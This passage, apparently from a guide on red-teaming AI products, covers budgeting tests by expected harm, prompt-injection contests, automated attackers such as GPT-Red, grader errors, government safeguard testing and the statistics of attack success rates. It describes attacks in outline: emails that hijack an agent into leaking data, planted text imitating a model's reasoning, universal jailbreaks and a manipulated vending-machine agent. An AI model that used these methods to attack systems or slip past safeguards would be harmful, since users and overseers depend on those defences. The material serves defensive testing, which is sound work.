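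In this invented example, a ten-person firm has 60 hours to test an email assistant that it is about to release. The assistant runs on a rented model. The figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Attack or failure | P | H | d | t | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that leaks mail | 0.3 | $500,000 | 0.6 | 30 hours | $3,000 |
| Access to another customer's data | 0.1 | $800,000 | 0.7 | 20 hours | $2,800 |
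| Offensive output | 0.5 | $20,000 | 0.8 | 10 hours | $800 |
| Weapons advice | 0.01 | $2 million | 0.1 | 40 hours | $50 |

The expected harm from the prompt injection without a test is 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000. The test has a 60% chance of leading to a fix, so it prevents $90,000 of that harm on average, or $3,000 for each of its 30 hours. The first three tests take exactly 60 hours and together prevent an expected $154,000 of harm. The firm doesn't test for weapons advice.

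Offensive output is the most likely failure in the table and weapons advice has the largest H, but neither ranks first. A team that ranked by likelihood alone would start by testing for rude emails, while one that ranked by severity alone would spend 40 of its 60 hours on a test with a one-in-ten chance of leading to a fix.

Suppose a frontier developer assesses weapons advice and also puts P at 0.01 and d at 0.1, but estimates H at $10 billion and t at 4,000 hours. The value is then $2,500 an hour, which would move weapons advice from a distant last place to third in the small firm's table, close behind the two kinds of data theft.

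The frontier developer's estimate of harm is 5,000 times larger than the firm's and its test takes 100 times as long, so each hour of testing is worth 50 times as much. The harm differs so much because it depends on what each release makes newly possible. Someone who wants weapons advice gains little from the email assistant if they can use the underlying model directly. The frontier developer may be making a dangerous capability available for the first time, and many other products may depend on its model. Its test takes longer because it needs specialists to judge whether the advice would help.

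The developer's estimates for other attacks would also be larger than the firm's, since a leak could affect millions of people, so weapons advice might not come first on its list either. But a developer that can pay for tens of thousands of hours of testing can run the weapons test without dropping the others.

### Expected harm or a threshold

An expected-harm rule directs testing hours to wherever the formula gives the highest value. Under a threshold rule, the organisation sets a severity level and must test for every harm above it, however unlikely it believes that harm to be. Frontier developers have their own thresholds, and a regulator's keyword list can have a similar effect by making some tests compulsory. NIST's profile recommends elements of both approaches, allocating resources by severity and likelihood but also planning tests for weapons and offensive cyber capabilities before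 developing a highly capable model.

The argument for the expected-harm rule is short:

1. Testing time is limited, so an hour on one attack is an hour lost to the others.
2. The team should use its time to prevent as much harm as it can.
3. The formula estimates how much harm an hour on each attack would prevent.
4. The team should therefore start with the attacks that have the highest values.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the formula can provide that estimate. The probabilities are guesses, though a table of precise figures can make them look like measurements. Microsoft's team notes that even after a prompt has produced a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again or which other prompts would work. NIST adds that some risks are unknown and that others are hard to estimate because people use these systems in many ways.

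The small firm can defend using these estimates because even large errors wouldn't change its decision. It would have to raise P for weapons advice from 0.01 to 0.16 before that test was worth as much per hour as the one for offensive output. The top two tests would swap places if P for the prompt injection fell below 0.28, but the firm is going to run both anyway. It would still be guessing if it didn't write the numbers down. A team that tests for leaks before rude emails has already judged how likely and harmful each is, and writing that judgement down at least gives colleagues a chance to disagree with it.

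This reply is much weaker for the frontier developer. Its weapons test is worth $25 an hour if P is 0.0001 and $25,000 an hour if P is 0.1. There have been too few cases, if any, to narrow that range, so the formula could put the test at either end of the list. A manager who needs to meet a launch date could also lower P from 0.01 to 0.001, which would cut the value to $250 an hour, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong.

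The formula also treats every hour of a test as equally useful, although the first few hours usually find the most obvious flaws. A team can correct for this by dividing each test into blocks and valuing each one separately. Suppose the firm thinks that the test for leaks has a 40% chance of leading to a fix after ten hours, 55% after 20 and 60% after 30. The first block is worth $6,000 an hour, the second $2,250 and the third $750. The last ten hours are worth slightly less than the test for offensive output, even though the test for leaks came first in the original table. The firm should therefore run the first ten hours, compare the value of continuing with that of the next test, and update its estimates as results arrive. This makes the ranking more accurate but requires more guesses.

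The threshold rule starts from the weakness of those guesses:

1. Some harms are so severe that nobody could repair them afterwards.
2. Estimates of how likely they are can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.
3. Wrongly skipping a test for such a harm costs far more than running a test that finds nothing.
4. The organisation should therefore test for these harms whatever likelihood it estimates.

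NIST's profile shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. In July 2024, it reported recent research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did, but it limited that conclusion to the best models at the time of the studies. A developer that used the finding to set P would have had to reconsider that estimate for each more capable model, whereas a threshold rule would have required the test each time.

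An unnecessary test does little harm only if there is time to spare. If the ten-person firm had to run the full weapons test, which it lacks the expertise to do well, it would have 20 hours left. It could use them to check for access to other customers' data, but the expected harm it prevented would fall from $154,000 to $58,000, and its customers would be more likely to lose their mail.

A threshold rule also has to take some account of likelihood. With enough imagination, someone could connect almost any product to a catastrophe, and a team that had to test for every such harm would never finish. Microsoft's capability filter sets a reasonable minimum by letting the team leave out a harm if the model clearly lacks the knowledge or tools to contribute to it. NIST's suggestion has a similar limit, since it applies to highly capable models. A threshold rule is less vulnerable to wishful thinking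 about P, but a manager who wants to avoid a test can still argue that the harm falls just below the threshold.

A duty to test does not specify how much testing is enough, so an hour of careless testing would comply with the rule as stated. An organisation that adopts a threshold also has to set a minimum effort for each test and decide how to respond to a bad result. NIST recommends minimum performance or assurance criteria for approving a release, and a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.

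A threshold is the better rule for a frontier developer when its model could plausibly help someone cause a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate P well enough to justify skipping the test, and the developer can add hours rather than take them from other work. It can use the formula to divide the rest of its budget. The ten-person firm should find out what the model's developer has tested and whether its own product adds any dangerous capability, such as access to specialist tools or data. If it doesn't, the firm should spend its 60 hours according to expected harm.

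### Keeping hours for open exploration

A more basic weakness of both rules is that a team can apply them only to harms and attacks it has thought of. The growth of ATLAS from 66 to 101 techniques in about eight months suggests that lists go out of date quickly. Some of the additions may be old methods that MITRE had not yet described, so the increase doesn't measure how fast attackers invent new ones. But a team that relied on the September list would have missed the additions either way.

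It seems sensible to reserve part of the budget for testers to explore the system without a list. Microsoft's experience offers some support for this. Its team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive than older chatbots, and wondered what a criminal could do with one. The testers jailbroke a model, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They produced a working demonstration of an automated scam that could hold a spoken conversation. Existing safety benchmarks would have been little help because they measure harms that people already recognise. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was another unexpected finding.

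These are success stories, and they don't show how many hours of exploration found nothing. The formula can't supply the missing estimate, since P and H are unknown for an attack that nobody has imagined, but it can show what an organisation gives up by reserving hours for exploration. In the invented case, the least valuable ten hours are the last block of the test for leaks, which would prevent an expected $7,500 of harm. Ten hours of exploration would match that if they had a 1.5% chance of finding and fixing a flaw that would otherwise cause $500,000 of harm.

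A larger reserve costs more per hour because it displaces more valuable tests. To free 30 hours, the firm would also have to give up the test for offensive output and the second block of the test for leaks. The total loss would be $38,000, and exploration would need a 7.6% chance of preventing the same $500,000 harm to make up for that. The firm can't know whether the real chance is nearer 1% or 10%. Still, ten hours looks reasonable for a new product with unfamiliar features, while half the budget would be hard to defend. A minor update to a product the firm has explored several times may warrant fewer than ten.

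Testers may also spend the time on the easiest harms, as they did in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. The firm could reduce this risk by excluding attacks already in its table and giving some of the hours to a person who didn't help write the table. Someone in customer support, for example, may know that users forward medical letters to the assistant, a use its engineers never considered.

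The reserve can't make up for skills that the team lacks. In ten hours, the small firm is unlikely to discover a new way to hide instructions in sound, but it could well discover that the assistant copies private calendar notes into replies. A frontier developer can hire people for the harder search and give them months. Testers in both organisations should record what they tried, what they found and how many hours they spent. The organisation can then give any new weakness its own row in the next table and use the hours as some evidence for how large the next reserve should be.

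## Who does the attacking: staff, outside experts, crowds and software

The problems found in an hour of testing depend on who or what does the testing. The ten-person firm estimated that its test for leaks had a 60% chance of leading to a fix. That estimate would change if the firm used a professional hacker, several hundred strangers competing for prizes, or a program running overnight.

| Source of attacks | Tends to find | Main costs | Tends to miss |
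|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Flaws that depend on how the product works | Salaries, and time away from other work | Whatever the builders also failed to imagine |
| Contracted specialists | Serious failures in their own field | Fees, and time to arrange contracts and access | Failures outside that field |
| Government institutes | Ways past a developer's whole set of safeguards | The developer's time to provide access and make repairs | Harms with no bearing on national security |
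| Paid crowds and competitions | Many different attacks on the same task | Prizes, a platform and judging | Harms outside the set tasks |
| Bug bounties | Flaws in a live product that few people would think to look for | Rewards, and staff to sort the reports | Whatever the rules exclude |
| Automated red teaming | Working variations on a known kind of attack | Computing, setup and checking the results | Harms that the grader can't recognise |

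### Staff and hired specialists

Employees can start testing immediately and retest a fix on the day a colleague makes it. They know which permissions the product has, while an outsider may need a signed agreement before seeing them. Their familiarity with the product is also a weakness, because an engineer who assumed that nobody would forward a 200-page contract to the email assistant will probably assume it again when testing.

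Specialists are most useful where an ordinary tester couldn't recognise a failure. Any engineer can see that an assistant has sent a bank statement to a stranger, but it takes a biologist to judge whether laboratory instructions would work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes campaigns in which experts attacked the model's biological safeguards. With sustained effort, they got the model to give forbidden help, but a separate model that screens conversations caught the most serious of these jailbreaks. The failures therefore helped OpenAI check that this second safeguard worked.

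Few companies could match the scale of this work. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's other tests of its biological safeguards that year included three campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

### Crowds, contests and bounties

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection contest, sponsored by UK AISI and several frontier developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent was partway through a task, and entrants wrote the text of one email, file or web page that it would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action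 and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

The entrants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the platform, the judging and the time of entrants who won nothing. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so there was little sign that the crowd was running out of ideas.

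A few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results, much as about 50 workers produced most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study. A contest is therefore partly a way to find good attackers. It is less useful for finding new harms, because the organisers had already chosen what each attack should achieve. They also showed entrants the whole conversation before the attack, which a real attacker usually couldn't see, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message.

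A bug bounty can reach people a company would never think to hire, but its rules affect what they look for. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The threshold spares staff from chasing reports they can't confirm, but it also excludes attacks that work 10% of the time, which a criminal might still find worth sending to a million people.

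### How an automated attacker works

Suppose the email assistant's maker wants software to look for prompt injections. A typical tool works in five steps:

1. **Set the task.** A person specifies the goal and what the attacker may control. Here, the goal is to make the assistant send a dummy bank statement to an outside address, and the attacker may write only the body of one incoming email.
2. **Generate.** A language model writes a candidate email.
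3. **Try.** The software puts the email in a test mailbox and asks the assistant to summarise the day's messages.
4. **Grade.** A program or another model checks whether the assistant sent the statement.
5. **Refine.** The attacking model receives the result, often with the assistant's full reply, and writes a new version. The loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

The last step makes the test adaptive. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared an attacking model that made separate attempts with one that could revise its earlier attempts. Given the same number of tries, the model that could revise succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest when that number was large.

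Several tools for this work are free to download. Garak, which Nvidia supports, sends a library of mostly fixed attacks to a model and runs detectors over the answers, so it is closer to a static test. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for building longer attacks, in which a model bases each message on the target's last reply. Promptfoo is designed for testing applications and can generate attacks from a description of what the product does. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to hold simulated conversations with the target, with invented users and tools, and another to score the transcripts. It is mainly for finding bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving a user, so it would be a poor first choice for finding leaks in an email assistant.

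A firm that tests with only one tool can conclude that its system is well defended when the attack was just badly chosen. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) compares six attack methods on agents built from different combinations of models and software, and none worked against every combination. Three methods that add or search for unusual text often did worse than making the harmful request directly, probably because the odd text made the agents more likely to flag the request as harmful.

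### Where the grader goes wrong

Grading errors do more damage in an automated test than in a fixed one because they affect what the attacker tries next. The attacker may produce more attempts like one the grader wrongly counted as a success, or abandon an approach that works because the grader missed a real success.

Wallace and colleagues give an example of the first error. A model had instructions never to output certain symbols, and a program checked its answers for them. When the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, the program counted the characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack, though no reasonable person would call it one. Their attacking models often exploited ambiguous cases like this.

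An attacker can also cheat by stepping outside the threat model, such as by changing the output of a tool that no outsider could control. Or they can supply harmful material and ask the model to translate it, which produces a harmful-looking answer but gives the attacker nothing new. OpenAI's researchers used a mixture of programs and language models to reject invalid attacks automatically, and inspected samples themselves. Even so, when they replayed the Gray Swan contest's human attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader wrongly recorded one success, which a person had to correct.

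Prompt injection is especially hard to grade because the attacker may want anything from a stolen password to a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers all these goals, and proposes generating a separate grading rule for each. In the Gray Swan contest, a program checked for the forbidden action, and a language model scored from 0 to 10 how well the reply met criteria such as hiding the attack. The pass mark for that score was based on experience from earlier contests.

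The firm should grade attacks on the email assistant by what happened in the mailbox wherever it can. Graders can verify whether the statement left the mailbox, but they will disagree about whether a reply "seems compromised". Someone should still read a sample of both the successful and the failed attacks.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained for the job

The tools above usually use an existing model as the attacker, but OpenAI has trained its own. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early version, which looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI then trained further using about as much computing power as it used for the equivalent stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

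GPT-Red trains through self-play, alongside the models it attacks. In each round, the software chooses a task, a defending model and one place where an outsider could plant text, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits its best one. If the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red earns nothing. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to do nothing.

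In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods that worked well against it. Training the attacker against several defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety. Variety matters to a developer that wants to repair a whole class of flaws, because training a model on many versions of one attack does little to prepare it for a different one. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a red-teaming method should be judged partly by how many distinct techniques it can make work, and notes that frontier developers' systems can't yet be compared this way because those developers judge variety by inspection or use unpublished lists of strategies.

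OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but the ordinary copy stalled on the harder ones.

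OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary greatly with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attempts to override a developer's instructions from within the chat | 0.05% succeed |
| New prompt injections by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Strong attacks, tasks and a subject area that researchers kept out of training | The model resists more than half, and up to 89% in the best case |
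| Recorded attacks by the contest's human entrants | None succeeds, after one correction |

The first figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), shows mainly that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the attacker used to train it. The last comes from a static test of old attacks. The third is the most informative about an unfamiliar attacker, and it is much less reassuring. *AutoPI* cites earlier research on twelve defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to the defences, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them. Unlike those defences in their original tests, GPT-5.6 has faced an adaptive attacker, but a different one might succeed more often.

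GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that people still find attacks it misses, and that OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack a person found and asks for every variation.

According to the same article, an early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of attack in which planted text imitates the target model's own private reasoning. After the article was published, a team unconnected with OpenAI told the magazine that it had found a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning hackathon entry. OpenAI says that its system found the attack first. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which seems wise, but the outside team found much the same weakness without access to it, so a developer shouldn't assume that criminals lack the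 attacks such a system finds.

### People against programs

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers. It recreated the scenarios from the Gray Swan contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, and had GPT-Red write new attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

Some of the gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it did about as well as the humans. When researchers let it test and revise its attacks, it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did better still.

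The 13% is a doubtful measure of what people can do. Contest entrants could switch freely among models and scenarios, so nobody was assigned to break GPT-5.1 in every scenario. OpenAI's announcement describes the result as a share of scenarios, while the technical paper calls it an average attack success rate. If the figure is an average over human attacks, the best entrants together may have broken far more than 13% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because humans may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

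An earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles, most of which asked them to extract a secret from a chatbot. Users chose for themselves whether to automate. Those who used software for at least part of a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates are per user and puzzle, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

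The study can't show that automation caused the difference. Users weren't assigned to a method at random, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled or more determined. Automated sessions also made far more attempts. If someone gave up trying by hand and then wrote a successful script, the success counted towards automation. But people tended to automate the hardest puzzles, which would make automation look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using software from the timing and content of messages, and language models made many of those decisions. They expect they labelled some manual sessions as automated. They also work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the puzzle platform.

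In one puzzle, an automated session attacked a chatbot connected to a database and succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. In another, a person got the secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. Successful manual solvers were usually faster than automated ones, though people had little reason to write software for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes.

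Newer models need less human help with red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 red-teaming challenges, of which frontier models solved up to 61% by themselves. On difficult tasks, the models were claimed to be more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

In much of this evidence, success is easy to check because the attacker either obtains the secret or doesn't. Many harms are harder to check. For example, no program can reliably confirm that a chatbot has given dangerous encouragement to a distressed teenager, and software can't refine its attacks if it can't tell whether they worked. The evidence supports using software for the repetitive search for leaks and unauthorised actions, while people choose the goals and test for harms that require judgement.

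### How instructions change the result

Both people and programs need instructions, and some of the researchers who had warned of security theater examined how much the wording matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which instructions differed. Some testers had 30 minutes and others two weeks. Some instructions were a single line telling the tester to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to more than 500 words and listed detailed categories of harm.

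The team then ran an experiment using five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attempts in all. After discarding failed responses, they had 20,812 results.

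| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, or as one specific example | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some effects are larger than the averages suggest. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, attacks concerning physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly, but only 5.3% when they named a specific danger against which the model had strong defences. For psychological harm, naming a specific example gave the highest success rate. More detailed instructions can direct the attacker to either a weak point or the strongest defence.

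The evidence on level of detail is the strongest because the researchers varied it deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so their apparent effects could come from some other feature of those texts. A single model graded every result. The team found the same patterns when it used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target, but it didn't test human attackers, who may respond differently.

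A small organisation can act on this cheaply by running the same test with two or three differently worded instructions. It may also help to give the grader the full definition of harm and the attacker a shorter description with examples, though this study did not test that arrangement. A developer that publishes an attack success rate should also publish, or at least describe, the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that the rate can't be interpreted otherwise.

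### What government testers receive and find

Government institutes can obtain access that most outsiders never get. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI both have voluntary agreements with OpenAI. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave its testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
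- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
- the ability to switch off particular safeguards, including account bans.

UK AISI's testers had access that real attackers lack, which let them examine one safeguard at a time and see why a monitor had or hadn't raised an alarm. They met with OpenAI's team about once a week and attacked each new version as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to retrain some of its filters, fix its policy enforcement and close gaps that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would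 probably have lost the account before finishing.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. Its team found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which let it take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with expertise in only software security or only language models might have missed this attack.

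These details come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership well, but it also reported a less flattering result for GPT-5.5. Before the release in April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's safeguards against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. Expert testers needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The news site The Decoder reports the same facts from UK AISI's side.

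OpenAI also says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found in its separate campaigns with outside experts. That is reassuring about attacks the company already knew of, but it doesn't replace a second attempt by the team that had just broken the safeguards in less than a working day.

### The case for independent testers

The argument for outside testers is that a company has an interest in passing its own test. Without meaning to deceive anyone, its staff may choose easy attacks, interpret doubtful results generously or stop once they have a good score. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". Customers and regulators can also do little to check an internal result, because they can't see which attacks the staff didn't try.

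Outside testers are only partly independent. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism, and the company still decides what the contractor can see. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's terms, reports that OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors may still hope to be hired again. A government institute doesn't depend on such fees, but a developer that grants it access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

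Publication is the hardest condition to settle. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews assessors' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. Some control is justified, since publishing a working universal jailbreak would help criminals, but a company could also use it to suppress an embarrassing finding. A fair compromise would be to withhold the method but always let testers publish whether they succeeded, how long it took and whether they checked the repair. The GPT-5.5 system card includes all three facts, although OpenAI published them, not the testers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* partly supports this compromise. It says that assessments should disclose the system tested, the tools and resources available, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and the checks on the results.

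UK AISI's work in 2025 shows that a company can give outside testers deep access when it wants to. Critics could still argue that access matters more than independence, because internal testers know the system better and can work on it every day. This objection is strong against token outside tests, in which someone with a week and a public login may find nothing useful. Outside testing also brings risks, as the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI showed. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remains.

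Independence is therefore most valuable when the result has to persuade someone else. A firm looking for bugs in next month's release will usually get more from its own staff and software. A developer claiming that its safeguards can stop a determined criminal needs testers who have no stake in the result, have enough access to make a serious attempt, and can attack the version that will ship. The test of GPT-5.5 only partly met the last condition, because UK AISI broke an earlier set of safeguards and couldn't verify the final set. OpenAI also supplied the harmful requests, so even a successful defence would have provided little evidence that the safeguards could stop requests the company hadn't thought of.

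### What a small organisation can obtain

A small organisation can use its own staff and the open tools immediately. The software is free, but providers may charge for each request to the models that write, answer and grade the attacks, so the organisation should set a spending limit before leaving a test to run overnight. An engineer also has to build a test mailbox, write a check for each goal and read the results.

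A small firm can usually afford a specialist for a few days, and should choose the specialist's work carefully. For the email firm, testing whether users can access other customers' data is a good candidate, because it depends on conventional security skills that a three-engineer team may lack and a mistake there would expose every customer. Testing for offensive output needs no specialist, so a colleague in customer support can spend an afternoon on it.

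The firm can run a private bounty for a few invited hunters if somebody has time to read the reports. A public bounty can bring more reports than a small team can check. The firm can't realistically run a contest as large as Gray Swan's, but it can adapt that contest's scenarios to its own assistant, because the organisers have published the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight model.

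Government testers are likely to remain unavailable to an organisation unless its model could contribute to a serious national-security threat. Only OpenAI can use GPT-Red. A firm that rents GPT-5.6 benefits from the training GPT-Red provided, but still has to test its own product.

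## What test results show and when testing can stop

A test produces a record of attempts and successes, such as 20 leaks in 400 attempts or none in 400. The conclusions the team can draw from either result depend on how it chose the attacks and how many tries a real attacker would get.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a prompt injection against the email assistant works 4.7% of the time. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

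1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email a criminal sends has a 4.7% chance of succeeding, sending ten gives a 38% chance of at least one success, and sending 100 gives a 99% chance. The assistant's maker could truthfully publish any of these figures, so a customer can't compare two products without knowing how many attempts each figure is based on.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The table compares the formula's predictions with prompt injection results from two system cards, which are developers' reports of a model's tests at release. The third row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, and the others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

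| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, recorded attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recorded attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, adaptive attacker, coding tasks | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 5, adaptive attacker, tasks operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

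The formula's prediction is too high in every row because some targets are much weaker than others. In the last test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all on the same task. The average success rate was 0.54%, but the rate was about 7.5% on that task and zero on the rest. A developer should therefore report the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios broken and the number of attempts per scenario.

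The formula's predictions can also be too low when an attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first. In the adaptive tests, any such learning was too weak to offset the differences between tasks.

The recorded attacks come from a follow-up to the Gray Swan contest, with 28 new scenarios. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts was the lowest of any model tested, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, was at 16.5%. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. These figures can't be compared with the contest results in the Opus 4.5 card, which used an older collection of attacks. Anthropic has since retired that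 collection because its models did so well on it that the results no longer showed differences between them.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the email firm draws n attacks at random from some pool, tries each once, and they all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set that chance to 5%:

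(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If every attempt at an attack fails, a firm can estimate an upper limit on the attack's success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test with no successes would occur less than one time in 20.

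The rule assumes that the grader notices every success. If it misses one in four, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23%. But if one attempt fails in an environment, the other nine probably will too, so it is safer to count environments. This raises the limit to 2.3% of environments, which still assumes that the environments were a random sample, although Anthropic did not choose them at random.

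Retesting after each repair can make a clean result almost meaningless. If an attack works 1% of the time, a run of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that no attempt succeeds. If a team makes ten ineffective repairs and runs 300 attempts after each, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean run. The team should report all its runs, including those before the last repair.

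### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July, the AI research non-profit FAR.AI published a large comparison of safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tested the flagship models of four developers for universal jailbreaks, using requests in five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in any one domain.

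The researchers assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, such as invented personas, fictional settings and ways of encoding text. They adapted most of the blocks from public sources. More than 100 million combinations are possible. Software drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages:

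1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and went on to the next stage in any domain where it worked on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
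|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

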